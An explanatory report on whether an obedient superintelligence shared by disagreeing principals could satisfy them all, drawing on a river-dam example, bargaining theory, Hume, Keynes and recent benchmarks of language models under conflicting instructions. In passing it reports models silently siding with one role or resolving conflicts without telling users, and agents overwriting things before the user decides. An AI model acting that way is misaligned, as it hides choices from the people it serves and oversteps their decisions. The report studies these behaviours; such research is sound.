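# Whether a superintelligent servant can satisfy commanders who disagree

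## The claim, and the kinds of conflict it covers

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. Research on controlling one usually starts with one person, or one group in close agreement, giving it orders. This report covers the case where several people or governments, called the principals, jointly command one superintelligence, called the servant, and want different things from it. The servant has no aims of its own and obeys the principals, so any trouble comes from their disagreement. Optimists expect that disagreement to matter very little, because a servant so much more productive than humans, and so much better at searching for solutions, would nearly always find something that satisfies everyone. Sceptics expect fights over rank, power, territory and values to go on as before.

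*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives two examples. In one, two nations, allies or adversaries, consider deploying one extremely powerful AI together. In the other, a couple buys a household robot and gives it conflicting commands. In both cases, the parties could instead get a machine each. The couple could then have two robots working against each other, and the nations could enter an arms race, with less time for either to check that its system is safe. Whether a shared servant can satisfy everyone therefore affects whether the parties agree to share one. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later paper on the same problem, adds an office assistant that a whole team controls and a security system that several companies or nations share.

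### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that nearly every conflict between principals has an option they all accept because it gives each of them what they wanted. The weak form is that most conflicts shrink until they are not worth fighting over, though someone may still get slightly less than they wanted.

Public statements about AI tend to conflate ending conflicts over scarce resources with ending conflict in general. Time reported that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected global conflicts over scarce resources to dissipate once AI reaches human-level generality, and an era of peace to follow. In February 2026 he was still forecasting "radical abundance", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. But an end to conflicts over scarce resources would bring peace only if most conflicts are about scarce resources.

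More detailed accounts of the idea are more cautious. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, defends something like the weak form, arguing that fighting over a vastly larger stock of resources gains the winner little. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes closer to the strong form. It calls two moral views "resource-compatible" when some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might settle on one society whose members have plenty of each. Enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates could spend a long time searching for such arrangements. But Forethought expects this to succeed in many cases rather than nearly all. It thinks large mutual gains are especially unlikely between views that do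 not discount the future and that value each further unit of resources as much as the last.

The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose two governments have a thousand disputes, of which 990 concern things like fishing quotas, tariffs and radio frequencies, and ten concern who governs a border province and whose army is stronger. A servant that settles the 990 has settled 99 per cent of the disputes, but if the governments would go to war only over the other ten, it has settled very little of what is at stake. Optimists and sceptics may disagree partly because optimists count the conflicts while sceptics weigh them by importance.

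### One river and two principals

Suppose two principals, A and B, share a servant. A orders it to dam a river at a gorge because A wants electricity for its towns. B orders it to leave the gorge undammed because B wants salmon to get upstream to breed. A principal's order is what it tells the servant to do, and its interest is what it wants the order to achieve. A's and B's orders contradict each other, but their interests might not. Each principal scores the outcomes from 0 to 10 by its own interest and on its own scale, so an 8 for A is not necessarily equivalent to an 8 for B.

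| Option | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dam | 10 | 0 |
| No dam | 0 | 10 |
| Half-height dam | 4 | 4 |
| Dam with a well-designed fish channel | 8 | 7 |

The feasible set is all the outcomes the servant can bring about, which for now are these four. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one principal better off and none worse off. Replacing the half-height dam with the fish channel is one, since A goes from 4 to 8 and B from 4 to 7. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement, which here are the full dam, no dam, and the fish channel. Outcomes on the frontier aren't necessarily fair, since the full dam is one of them and gives B nothing. The starting point also matters, because if the river runs free today, B loses three points under the fish channel and has no reason to accept it without something in return.

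Critch describes the frontier mathematically. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the servant puts on A's score, and 1 − *w* the weight on B's. If the servant may also choose between plans by lottery, then a plan is Pareto optimal, in Critch's sense that no other plan is better for both principals, exactly when it has the highest weighted total for some value of *w*. Lotteries add options between the existing plans. For example, a coin toss between the full dam and no dam is worth 5 to each principal in expectation, which beats the half-height dam.

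In the river case, the fish channel's weighted total is 8*w* + 7(1 − *w*). That is higher than the total for no dam, 10(1 − *w*), when *w* is above 3/11 (about 0.27), and higher than the total for the full dam, 10*w*, when *w* is below 7/9 (about 0.78). Outside that range, the servant gives one side everything. However clever the servant is, the principals have to set *w* themselves, by bargaining or by whatever they do when bargaining fails.

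### Better search and a larger feasible set

Capability can help A and B in two ways, one of which is search. If ordinary engineers could have built the fish channel but nobody had thought of it, finding it is a gain from search alone. Search can move the principals to the frontier but not beyond it.

The other way is to enlarge the feasible set. Suppose the servant invents a power plant that needs no river and supplies all of A's towns. Both principals now score 10, and the servant builds the plant whatever the value of *w*. The line between the two ways is a little blurry, because a servant able to invent the plant could in some sense have built it all along. The option is new only compared with what the principals could manage without the servant.

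The strong form of the claim is that nearly every conflict has an option like the power plant, so the principals hardly ever need to agree on *w*. The weak form is that most conflicts have an option worth, say, 9.8 to each. A and B could still disagree about *w*, but either would gain at most 0.2 by getting entirely their own way.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) offers a less artificial case. A planner cares mostly about consumers who want meat and slightly about the welfare of animals. While the economy is small, the planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the economy is large enough, even a tiny concern for animals leads the planner to discourage it. Bioengineered meat substitutes would remove the incompatibility altogether. Growth and the substitutes both enlarge the feasible set, the first by adding more of the same goods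 and the second by adding a new one. The paper also mentions that consumers might re-engineer their own taste buds to prefer plants. This changes what people want instead of supplying it, so a servant that did it to a principal unasked could hardly claim to have satisfied the original order.

### The kinds of conflict

The power plant resolves the conflict only because A wanted the dam for its electricity. If A instead wanted to be able to cut off B's water in a crisis, cheap electricity wouldn't satisfy it. By changing the interests involved, we can use the same river to illustrate each kind of conflict that the claim has to cover.

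| Kind of conflict | What clashes | On the river |
|---|---|---|
| Logically incompatible orders | No possible outcome satisfies both orders as worded | "Dam the gorge" and "leave the gorge undammed" |
| Resources | Both orders draw on something of which there is too little | A wants the water for its crops and B wants it for its cities |
| Rank | Each principal wants to stand above the other | Each wants to own the tallest dam in the region |
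| Power | One principal wants control over the other, or over the servant | A wants to be able to shut off B's water |
| Indivisible things | The thing loses its value to a claimant who has to share, split or copy it | Both hold the gorge sacred and each wants the whole of it |
| Values | One principal objects to what the other does with its own property | B thinks it wrong to dam any wild river, including those wholly inside A's borders |

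Real disputes mix these kinds of conflict. A government may want a dam for electricity, prestige and leverage, but publicly give electricity as its only reason. If the servant supplied the electricity some other way, the government would still want the dam, and the servant would learn that it had other reasons.

### Hume and Keynes on abundance

The idea that abundance would end quarrels over property is much older than AI. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume supposes that nature has given everyone, without work or uncertainty, all the external goods that the greediest appetite could want. He argues that nobody in such a world would have thought of justice, by which he chiefly means the rules of property. If someone took an object of mine, I could simply reach out for another of equal value, so the taking would not injure me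 and there would be no point in calling the object mine. As evidence, he points out that people leave air and water in common, since nature already supplies them without limit, and that they treat land the same way where it is fertile and the inhabitants are few. He adds that people in some countries may even own water but not land, because land is more plentiful there.

This argument assumes that whatever people lose can be replaced, which is not always true. The sacred gorge has no equal substitute, and there is only one first place. Nor could nature satisfy everyone's desire to rule everyone else. Hume seems to have seen at least part of this. He remarks that the poets' golden age had rivers of wine and milk, but that its greater advantage was the absence of avarice, ambition and cruelty. He also separately supposes boundless goodwill, which would make rules of property useless even if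 goods stayed scarce, and he takes the family as its nearest real example. The principals would have to supply this goodwill themselves, even if a servant could supply the abundance.

Justice can also have no use when people are in conflict. On Hume's account, its rules lapse in extreme want, as when survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever will save them. He also briefly imagines something like a superintelligence, an infinitely intelligent being that rules by deciding each case itself and gives the most to the most virtuous. He thinks that rule fails among humans because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. Better judgement would make merit easier to see, but it would do less to stop people overrating themselves, and an obedient servant, unlike Hume's ruler, cannot overrule them.

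Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, divided human needs into absolute and relative, a distinction Hume had left mostly implicit. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours' situation is, but feel relative needs only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that humanity might have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come close. He thought absolute needs could be satisfied, perhaps sooner than anyone expects, but that relative needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". If a servant doubles the wealth of both A and B, the richer of the two is still richer by the same ratio.

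People who cite this forecast in favour of abundance tend to leave out two things. Keynes assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, and he listed the determination to avoid wars and civil dissensions among the four things that would govern the pace of progress. He thought abundance needed peace, whereas Hassabis expects abundance to bring peace. Both could be true, but the order matters to principals who must agree on how to share a servant before it has produced anything. Keynes's two classes of needs also don't cover every conflict in the table. B's objection to dams inside A's borders is neither a need for more goods nor a wish to outrank A.

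Bostrom and colleagues set similar limits in their own case for generosity in a very rich world. They think a weakly supported value should get a small fraction of the resources if that is enough to satisfy it, nobody directly opposes it, and it competes with more popular values only for resources. When all three conditions hold, the weak form of the claim looks right, because a small share of a vast economy would give the value's holders nearly everything they want. B's wish for salmon in the river meets these conditions. B's wish that A build no dams on A's own rivers does not, because A directly opposes it and would do so at any level of wealth.

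## Orders that cannot both be carried out

No servant, however capable, can both dam a gorge and leave it undammed. But many orders that look contradictory are just too hard for anyone to carry out together today, and a superintelligence might manage both. Treating an order as the set of all outcomes that would satisfy it helps distinguish these cases.

### A test for two orders

If no outcome would satisfy both A's order and B's, the orders are logically incompatible, and making the servant more capable doesn't help. If some outcomes would satisfy both but the servant can't bring any of them about, the orders clash for now, and a more capable servant might be able to carry out both. If the servant can bring about at least one of these outcomes, it can already carry out both orders.

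If A orders that a dam stand in the gorge at noon on Monday, and B orders that there be no dam there at that moment, no outcome satisfies both. If B's order is for noon on Tuesday instead, a dam that stands at noon on Monday and is gone a day later would satisfy both. No human contractor could remove a large dam in a day, but a superintelligent servant perhaps could, so greater capability helps only in this second case.

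Resource conflicts are a special case of orders that clash for now. Say the river carries 100 units of water a day, and A orders at least 60 for its crops while B orders at least 70 for its cities. The servant can carry out either order alone, but to carry out both it needs another 30 units, which it might get by desalinating seawater. By contrast, suppose A orders the turbines to run at full power all spring, B orders that 99% of young salmon survive passing through them, and no existing turbine is gentle enough. The servant would have to invent a gentler turbine, because more water or money wouldn't help.

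There are limits to what *F* can ever contain. Suppose A orders the servant to send a question at noon to a space probe one light-hour away, and B orders it to deliver the probe's answer by one o'clock. The orders are logically consistent, but light takes two hours to make the round trip, so no servant could carry out both unless current physics is wrong.

With three or more principals, checking the orders in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose A wants a dam in either the gorge or the valley, B wants no dam in the gorge, and C wants no dam in the valley. Any two of these orders are compatible, but all three together are not. Each added order either shrinks the set of outcomes that satisfy everyone or leaves it unchanged. A servant shared by fifty governments therefore has a harder job than one shared by two, even if the governments are no more hostile to one another.

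### Minimum amounts and maximum amounts

The optimists' case is strongest for orders of the form "at least this much". If A wants at least *a* units, B wants at least *b*, and the stock is *R*, both orders can be carried out exactly when *a* + *b* is no more than *R*. A large enough stock therefore removes the conflict. A larger stock affects other kinds of order quite differently.

| A orders | B orders | How much water makes the orders compatible |
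|---|---|---|
| At least 60 units | At least 70 units | 130 units or more |
| At least 60 units | Whatever A's order leaves over | 60 units or more |
| At least 60 per cent | At least 60 per cent | No amount |
| As much as possible | As much as possible | No amount, if both orders are literal |

Read literally, "as much as possible" means all of the river's water. To satisfy both principals, the servant would need to hand out 2*R* units from a stock of *R*. The shortfall is *R*, so if the river carries 1,000 units instead of 100, the shortfall also rises from 100 to 1,000.

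On a milder reading, each principal wants as much water as possible given what the other gets. Any division that wastes no water then satisfies both orders, even one that gives A everything, so the servant can no longer use the orders to decide how to divide the water. Critch's weights don't help much either. If each principal's score is the amount of water it receives, the servant gives A all of it when *w* is above one half and B all of it when *w* is below one half. When *w* is exactly one half, all divisions that waste no water score equally. These results hold for a river of any size.

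Abundance eases the conflict well if only one principal wants as much as possible. If A is content with 60 units, B gets 40 per cent of a river of 100 units, 94 per cent of a river of 1,000 and 99.4 per cent of a river of 10,000. This fits the weak form of the claim.

The wording of an order doesn't always show whether a fixed amount would satisfy the commander. A government that asks for 60 units one year and 600 the next, after seeing the river grow, would probably never have been satisfied with a fixed amount.

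### Conditional orders

Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, describes an old puzzle called Jørgensen's dilemma. Logic seems to deal only with things that are true or false, and commands are neither, yet "Enter" and "Don't enter" plainly conflict. The usual response is to ask whether a command is satisfied instead of whether it is true, which is also how the test above works. Hansen, in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, denies that any such logic exists but accepts that people can reason about what they ought to do according to given commands, which is all a servant needs.

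Conditional commands complicate the test. Suppose A orders, "If the river floods, open the gates," and B orders, "If the river doesn't flood, keep the gates shut." No outcome satisfies both, because a river can't both flood and not flood. The test above therefore classes the orders as logically incompatible, even though any dam-keeper could follow them. On Vranas's account, a conditional command can be satisfied, violated or avoided, and the servant avoids A's command if the river doesn't flood. Two commands are then inconsistent only if every possible outcome violates at least one of them. So for conditional orders, *P* and *Q* should contain all the outcomes that don't violate the order, including those where its condition isn't met.

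Suppose that A, which farms upstream, orders the servant to open the dam's gates if the river floods, and that B, whose cities lie downstream, orders it to shut them if the river floods. These orders are not inconsistent on Vranas's definition, because the servant violates neither in a year without a flood. He calls them conditionally inconsistent, because the servant must violate one if a flood comes. A human dam-keeper can't prevent floods, but a superintelligent servant might be able to, and so avoid violating either order.

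Many of the gravest orders governments give are conditional, such as orders about what to do if the other side attacks. Preventing the condition from arising could be one of the most valuable things a shared servant does. But it would have to do so without violating anyone's other orders, and some principals might want the condition to arise.

### Orders about whom to obey

Principals can also give orders about whom to obey. Suppose A and B each tell the servant, "Obey nobody but me." If this means "obey me, and don't obey anyone else", the servant would have to both obey and disobey A, so the orders are logically incompatible.

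If A and B instead each forbid the servant only to obey anyone else, it can satisfy both orders but cannot obey both. A servant that had broken down would satisfy both by accident, since it would be obeying nobody. Vranas discusses a similar case, in which someone leaves a room without having heard the order to get out, and so arguably satisfies the order without obeying it. But if a working servant ignored B because A had told it to, it would be obeying A, which B forbade.

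To avoid this, the principals need a rule about orders that they both accept. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in tests of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Each instruction had a number, and the model was told to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflicted, or the later one if their numbers were equal. The rule always gives an answer, but it would work badly for two equal principals, because whoever spoke last would win and each would have a reason to keep repeating its orders.

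A and B could instead let the servant act only on orders that both approve. Neither could then overrule the other, but either could block any order, which favours whoever prefers things as they are. If the river runs free today, B can keep it that way by withholding approval.

Somebody has to choose among such rules. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that work for different people, notes that a single principal can settle any conflict by decree. When there are several independent principals, none of them has that power, so they have to reach a mutual agreement, follow a policy they agreed on in advance, or use an arbiter they all accept. A superintelligent servant could draft excellent policies, but it couldn't adopt one on the principals' behalf without taking sides on whose instructions for resolving conflicts count.

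### Compossible rights

Another approach is to limit in advance what each principal may order, so that incompatible orders never arise. The philosopher Hillel Steiner applies a version of this idea to rights in *An Essay on Rights*. He calls a set of rights compossible if it is possible to perform all the duties it imposes, and he holds that genuine rights must be compossible. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, he was arguing against the view that a right is just another name for an interest, which would mean that rights conflict whenever interests do.

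Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* compares rights to rights of way on a road. Drivers don't compare the importance of their journeys at every junction, because the rules already settle who goes first. That works only if the rules never give two drivers the right of way at once.

On the river, A might get authority over the gorge, while B gets authority over everything downstream and a guaranteed flow of 40 units. B must keep out of the gorge, and A must keep out of B's stretch and let 40 units through. As long as the river carries at least 40 units, both can perform all their duties. If A instead had a right to all the electricity it needs and B had a right to all the salmon it needs, the resulting duties could easily conflict in a dry year.

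Steiner thinks a set of rights is compossible only if the rights are "extensionally differentiable", which means, roughly, that the actions they cover don't overlap in the things, places and times they involve. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) objects that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because actions can overlap without interfering with each other, as when two people walk over the same bridge at the same time. If the objection is right, greater capability can make more sets of rights compossible. For example, A's right to run turbines might conflict with B's right to have salmon pass through the same water, but gentler turbines might remove the conflict.

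The sceptic objects that this approach keeps orders compatible partly by disallowing some of them. B may not order that A build no dams on A's own rivers, so the servant can obey everyone without giving B what it wanted. The approach also doesn't settle who should get the gorge in the first place.

### Rewording an order

When two orders contradict each other, the servant might try to reinterpret one of them. If A orders a dam and B forbids one, it could treat A's order as a request for electricity and build a power plant somewhere else. One objection is that the servant would then no longer be obeying A, because it would be carrying out an order it thinks A should have given.

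The objection is strong because any two orders become compatible if the servant may loosen them enough. Ross's paradox is a related problem in logic. "Post the letter" seems to imply "Post the letter or burn it", since anyone who posts the letter satisfies both. Vranas reports that intuitions about this inference conflict, and explains much of the conflict by distinguishing a weak from a strong sense of validity. But a servant that burned the letter would not have done what its principal asked, whichever sense is right.

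Optimists can reply that the servant should ask first. If A agrees that a power plant will do, A has changed its order, and the servant obeys the new one. If A insists on the dam, the conflict remains, but at least everyone knows about it. *ClashBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in conflicts over resources, similarly separates agents in its scoring that explain the conflict and leave the decision to the user from agents that shut down or overwrite something before the user has decided.

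This reply seems right but incomplete. Asking keeps the servant obedient, but it leaves the principals to remove the incompatibility, and they may choose not to. A might insist on the dam as a bargaining tactic even if it would gladly accept the power plant. Asking might also reveal to A an order that B wanted to keep private. And a servant that runs much of two economies can't ask about every clash, so the principals would have to tell it in advance which changes it may make without asking. Finding alternatives that A would accept is a separate search problem.

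### How current models handle conflicting orders

Today's language models usually don't ask for clarification when orders conflict. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 detailed requests for things like emails and travel plans, then added constraints that contradicted existing ones. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models were usually right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms.

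When told only to do the task, the same kinds of model tended not to mention conflicts. With one or two conflicts in the request, Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45 per cent of cases, asking for clarification in 36 per cent and resolving the conflict itself in the other 9. GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning the conflict 97.5 per cent of the time. A prompt telling GPT-4o to check for conflicts and ask about them made it ask in 96 per cent of conflicted requests, but also in 40 per cent of requests with no conflict. The four models that He and colleagues tested this way asked needless questions at rates of 22 to 53 per cent.

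ConInstruct has only one user, who can settle the conflict by answering. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave the model several. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, puts 26 models through three scenarios:

- Simulated colleagues with different levels of authority send instructions, some of which conflict, and the model must work out which to follow and then carry them out.
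- The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and must serve authorised users while refusing everyone else, including some who lie about their authority.
- The model schedules a meeting by collecting people's availability and finding a time that suits everyone who has to attend.

GLM-5.3 had the highest average, 90.5 out of 100, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 87.0. Conflict between users still made models worse at carrying out instructions, and scheduling was the hardest scenario.

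| Model | Accuracy when instructions agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Meetings scheduled successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Yang and colleagues also reran the scheduling task on four older models with one organiser speaking for everybody. The participants and their constraints were the same, but success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people, and more capable models will probably be better at that.

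Zhang and colleagues' numbered instructions come from ManyIH-Bench, a harder test of ranking. It has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, and a model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should take priority. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent. On coding tasks, the models' scores fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 points when the researchers went from six levels with no conflicts to twelve levels with up to eleven conflicts, although the number of instructions to follow stayed the same. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding score from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent. Models do much better with only two levels. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found average compliance of 84.6 per cent when the operator's standing instructions outranked the user's.

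Newer models still have this problem. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflict between agents that operate computers, GPT-6 Astra passed 28.7 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed about 25 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's average partial-success score was 66.8 per cent, so it often got much of a task right without completing it.

Developers may not need to rely on the model for ranking. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) puts the rules about authority and privacy into ordinary software around the model. The software sets each user's permissions before the model runs, gives precedence to the users with the most authority, and checks the model's replies. It raised instruction-following accuracy on Muses-Bench by up to 48.9 percentage points.

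These results are little evidence for or against the optimists' claim, because Muses-Bench and ManyIH-Bench mostly test whether a model obeys a ranking it has been given. In ManyIH-Bench, the model must follow the higher-ranked instruction and gets no credit for an answer that would serve both sides. Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with stated policies and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to later work. Their scheduling task comes closest to a search for a joint solution, but everyone in it wants the meeting to happen.

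Two other studies do not rank the instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different naming styles for the same piece of data. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the first won between 72 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before replying. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that later constraints were more likely to win, so the effect of order seems to depend on the model and the task. Laddha and colleagues also found that at most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

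*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) came nearer to the case of two equal principals by telling five small and medium-sized models to play two opposed roles at once, with equal authority and no rule for resolving conflicts. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96 per cent of answers, but they did not mention it in half of their answers to ordinary tasks. They took one side in 45 per cent of answers and compromised in 30 per cent. Even the compromises often favoured one side. When the roles were a buyer and a seller, 62 per cent leaned towards the buyer, and the seller would have had to read closely to notice.

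## Finding options that satisfy every principal

When A orders a dam and B forbids it, the servant can look for another option that both would accept. Human mediators did this long before AI. *Constructive Conflict* (1925), by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, describes three ways of dealing with a conflict: domination, where one side wins; compromise, where each side gives something up; and integration, where both sides get what they really wanted.

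Her example comes from a small room in the Harvard library. Another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut, so they opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. The other reader wanted more air, and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind from blowing directly on her, so neither gave up anything.

In the river dispute, the full dam and no dam are both domination, and the half-height dam is a compromise. The dam with a fish channel is a much better compromise, but each side still gives something up. Only the power plant that needs no river counts as integration by Follett's standard. So the strong form of the optimists' claim is that a superintelligence could integrate nearly every conflict. Follett made a weaker claim about human mediators, that people could often integrate where they now compromise, and she didn't deny that life contains tragedy. Her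 own solution also depended on the next room being empty. If people had been sitting there, opening that window might only have moved the draught to them.

Follett thought compromises tend not to last, because people who gave up part of what they wanted later try to get the rest. So principals who expect to share a servant for decades would have a reason to keep looking for something better than the fish channel, even after agreeing to build it.

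### From demands to interests

A mediator starts by asking what each demand is for. Follett describes a Massachusetts wage dispute in which the lowest-paid women earned eight or nine dollars a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could have expected to get that much at once, so the employers still didn't know what the women thought they should have.

Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, recommends arranging each side's interests as a tree, with more basic interests beneath the superficial ones. A may want the dam for electricity, the electricity for factories, and the factories for jobs. There are more ways to create jobs than to generate electricity, and more ways to generate electricity than to dam this gorge, so each step down the tree gives the servant more options. But the servant might find that A wants the dam to threaten B, in which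 case the conflict is worse than it looked.

Pruitt lists five methods of reaching a joint solution once the interests are known.

| Method | How it works | On the river |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the pie | The parties increase the resource they are competing for | The servant desalinates seawater |
| Nonspecific compensation | One side gets its way and repays the other in an unrelated form | A builds its dam and gives B a railway |
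| Logrolling | Each side gives way on the issues it cares less about | A decides about the gorge and B about a shared port |
| Cost cutting | One side gets its way at a lower cost to the other | A builds its dam with a fish channel |
| Bridging | A new option serves the main interest behind each demand | A gets a power plant elsewhere and the river runs free |

Expanding the pie depends mostly on how much the servant can produce. The other four depend more on how well it searches.

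### Trading across issues

Logrolling is the easiest method to quantify. Suppose A and B disagree about the gorge and about a port they both use. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about them, and earns half of an issue's points if it gets its way on half of that issue. A puts 80 points on the gorge and 20 on the port, and B does the reverse.

If A and B split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If A decides about the gorge and B about the port, each gets 80. If both instead put 80 points on the gorge and 20 on the port, whatever one side gains on either issue, the other loses, so their points add up to 100 under any division.

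Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measure the room for such trades with a number they call integrative potential. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, where cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match in their proportions:

IP = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two lists of weights. If A's weights are 80 and 20 and B's are 20 and 80, the top of the fraction is 80 × 20 + 20 × 80 = 3,200, and the bottom is 80² + 20² = 6,800. The fraction is about 0.47, so the integrative potential is about 0.53. If both have weights of 80 and 20, the fraction is 1 and the integrative potential is 0. The integrative potential reaches 1 only if neither side cares about any issue the other cares about.

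Trading also makes Critch's *w*, the weight that the servant gives to A's score, matter less. When the principals have opposite priorities, the servant gives A the gorge and B the port for any *w* between 0.2 and 0.8, so they could disagree widely about *w* and still want the same deal. When their priorities are identical, *w* determines who gets everything, as it did when both wanted as much of the river's water as possible.

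However, 80 points each is not enough for the weak form of the claim, which needs something like 98. With two issues and mirrored weights, each side would have to put 98 points on its favourite and 2 on the other. Adding issues doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there are a thousand issues, and each side's weight on each is a random number anywhere between zero and some maximum, unrelated to the other side's weight. If every issue goes to whoever cares more, each side ends up with about two thirds of its points. The result is better when each side cares intensely about a few issues and hardly at all about the rest, provided they are not the same few.

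Integrative potential also leaves out some solutions, because it depends only on the weights for issues already on the list. If the dam is the only issue, both sides put all 100 points on it and the integrative potential is 0, even though the power plant would satisfy them both. So a servant has to look for new terms as well as trades among existing ones.

### What negotiators miss

People often overlook good deals, even simple ones. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that pairs often settled on an outcome that was worse for both than another readily available one. Thompson and Hrebec call this the lose-lose effect. The clearest cases are issues on which both sides want the same thing. According to a later summary of the review, pairs failed to get the outcome they both preferred on such an issue in one in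 five agreements.

One reason people miss options that would satisfy everyone is that they assume none exist. In *Social perception in negotiation* (1990), Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators initially expect the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Thompson and Hrebec add that people sometimes settle for an outcome that is worse for both sides even when they know their interests are compatible, so better information wouldn't prevent every lose-lose agreement.

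The search can also be too large for people. A treaty with 30 clauses and four possible versions of each has 4³⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. Negotiators could consider the clauses one at a time if each clause's value to each side didn't depend on the others, but a clause about inspections may be worth much more alongside one about missiles. A superintelligent servant's greatest advantage over human mediators would probably be in searching these combinations.

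### Revising a deal after it has been made

In a January 2026 experiment, Yang and Nyarko (*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*) tested whether an AI mediator could improve deals that people had already made. Pairs of people recruited online negotiated the sale of a web domain, which a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In one group, their deal was final. In the other, GPT-4.1, already an old model by then, interviewed each side privately for three minutes, then proposed a revised deal that replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

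Of the 75 pairs in the second group who reached a deal and finished the study, 65 accepted the revision. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the group without the AI. They also thought their agreements were fairer.

The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and proposed a lower one in the other two. It added terms about other things:

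- when and how the buyer would pay, and when the sale would close (70 proposals)
- how the seller would transfer the domain and who would cover the fees (65)
- side promises between the parties (44)
- assurances about the domain, or related assets (33)
- written documentation (21)

Only 12 of the 75 original deals contained any terms besides the price, and some of those merely restated it. The AI therefore found improvements in parts of the deal that the parties had mostly ignored, and generally left the price alone. Any price change that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount, and either side could veto the revision, so a proposal that changed only the price would have had little chance. The AI could have offered a lower price in exchange for something else, but it rarely did.

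The interviews helped the AI avoid terms that only sounded attractive. Publicity, such as publicly crediting the other party, came up in 109 of the 152 interviews. Of the 105 people whose views on it were clear enough to classify, only 29 definitely wanted it.

Earlier software did much worse at improving finished deals. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 system that improved three of fourteen inefficient agreements, and a later study in which 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements reached better ones. Those systems relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and people had to reopen talks to improve a deal. GPT-4.1 instead asked people about their preferences after they had reached a deal, and drafted the new one itself.

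The study has several limits. It used one fictional sale with small stakes, and Yang and Nyarko measured how people felt about their deals, not what the deals were worth. The group without the AI had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or the promise of a "win-win" improvement. People also knew that their bonus of up to three dollars depended on all the terms of the agreement, which may have made a longer contract look better.

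For principals who are rivals, the most important limit is that Yang and Nyarko told all participants, before they negotiated, that they weren't competing with their partner for the bonus and that both could earn a high one. Participants therefore had no reason to reject a revision just because the other side gained more from it. Two governments worried about which of them is stronger would have that reason, and might turn down a deal that made both richer.

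### AI and human mediators in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch studied a more hostile situation. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue about a refund, the reviews and apologies. The 164 human participants all played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, and a smaller model controlled when GPT-5 intervened. People recruited online, who had no mediation training, mediated another 50, and the remaining 59 had no mediator.

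The AI suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Its advantage over them in the two sides' combined points was also larger in disputes with more integrative potential, though this result was marginal (*p* = 0.056). Taken separately, the result was significant for the seller's points but not for the buyer's. By the same formula as before, a seller with the average weights in this study would have had an integrative potential of only about 0.08 with this buyer, because both cared most about the refund and so had little to trade.

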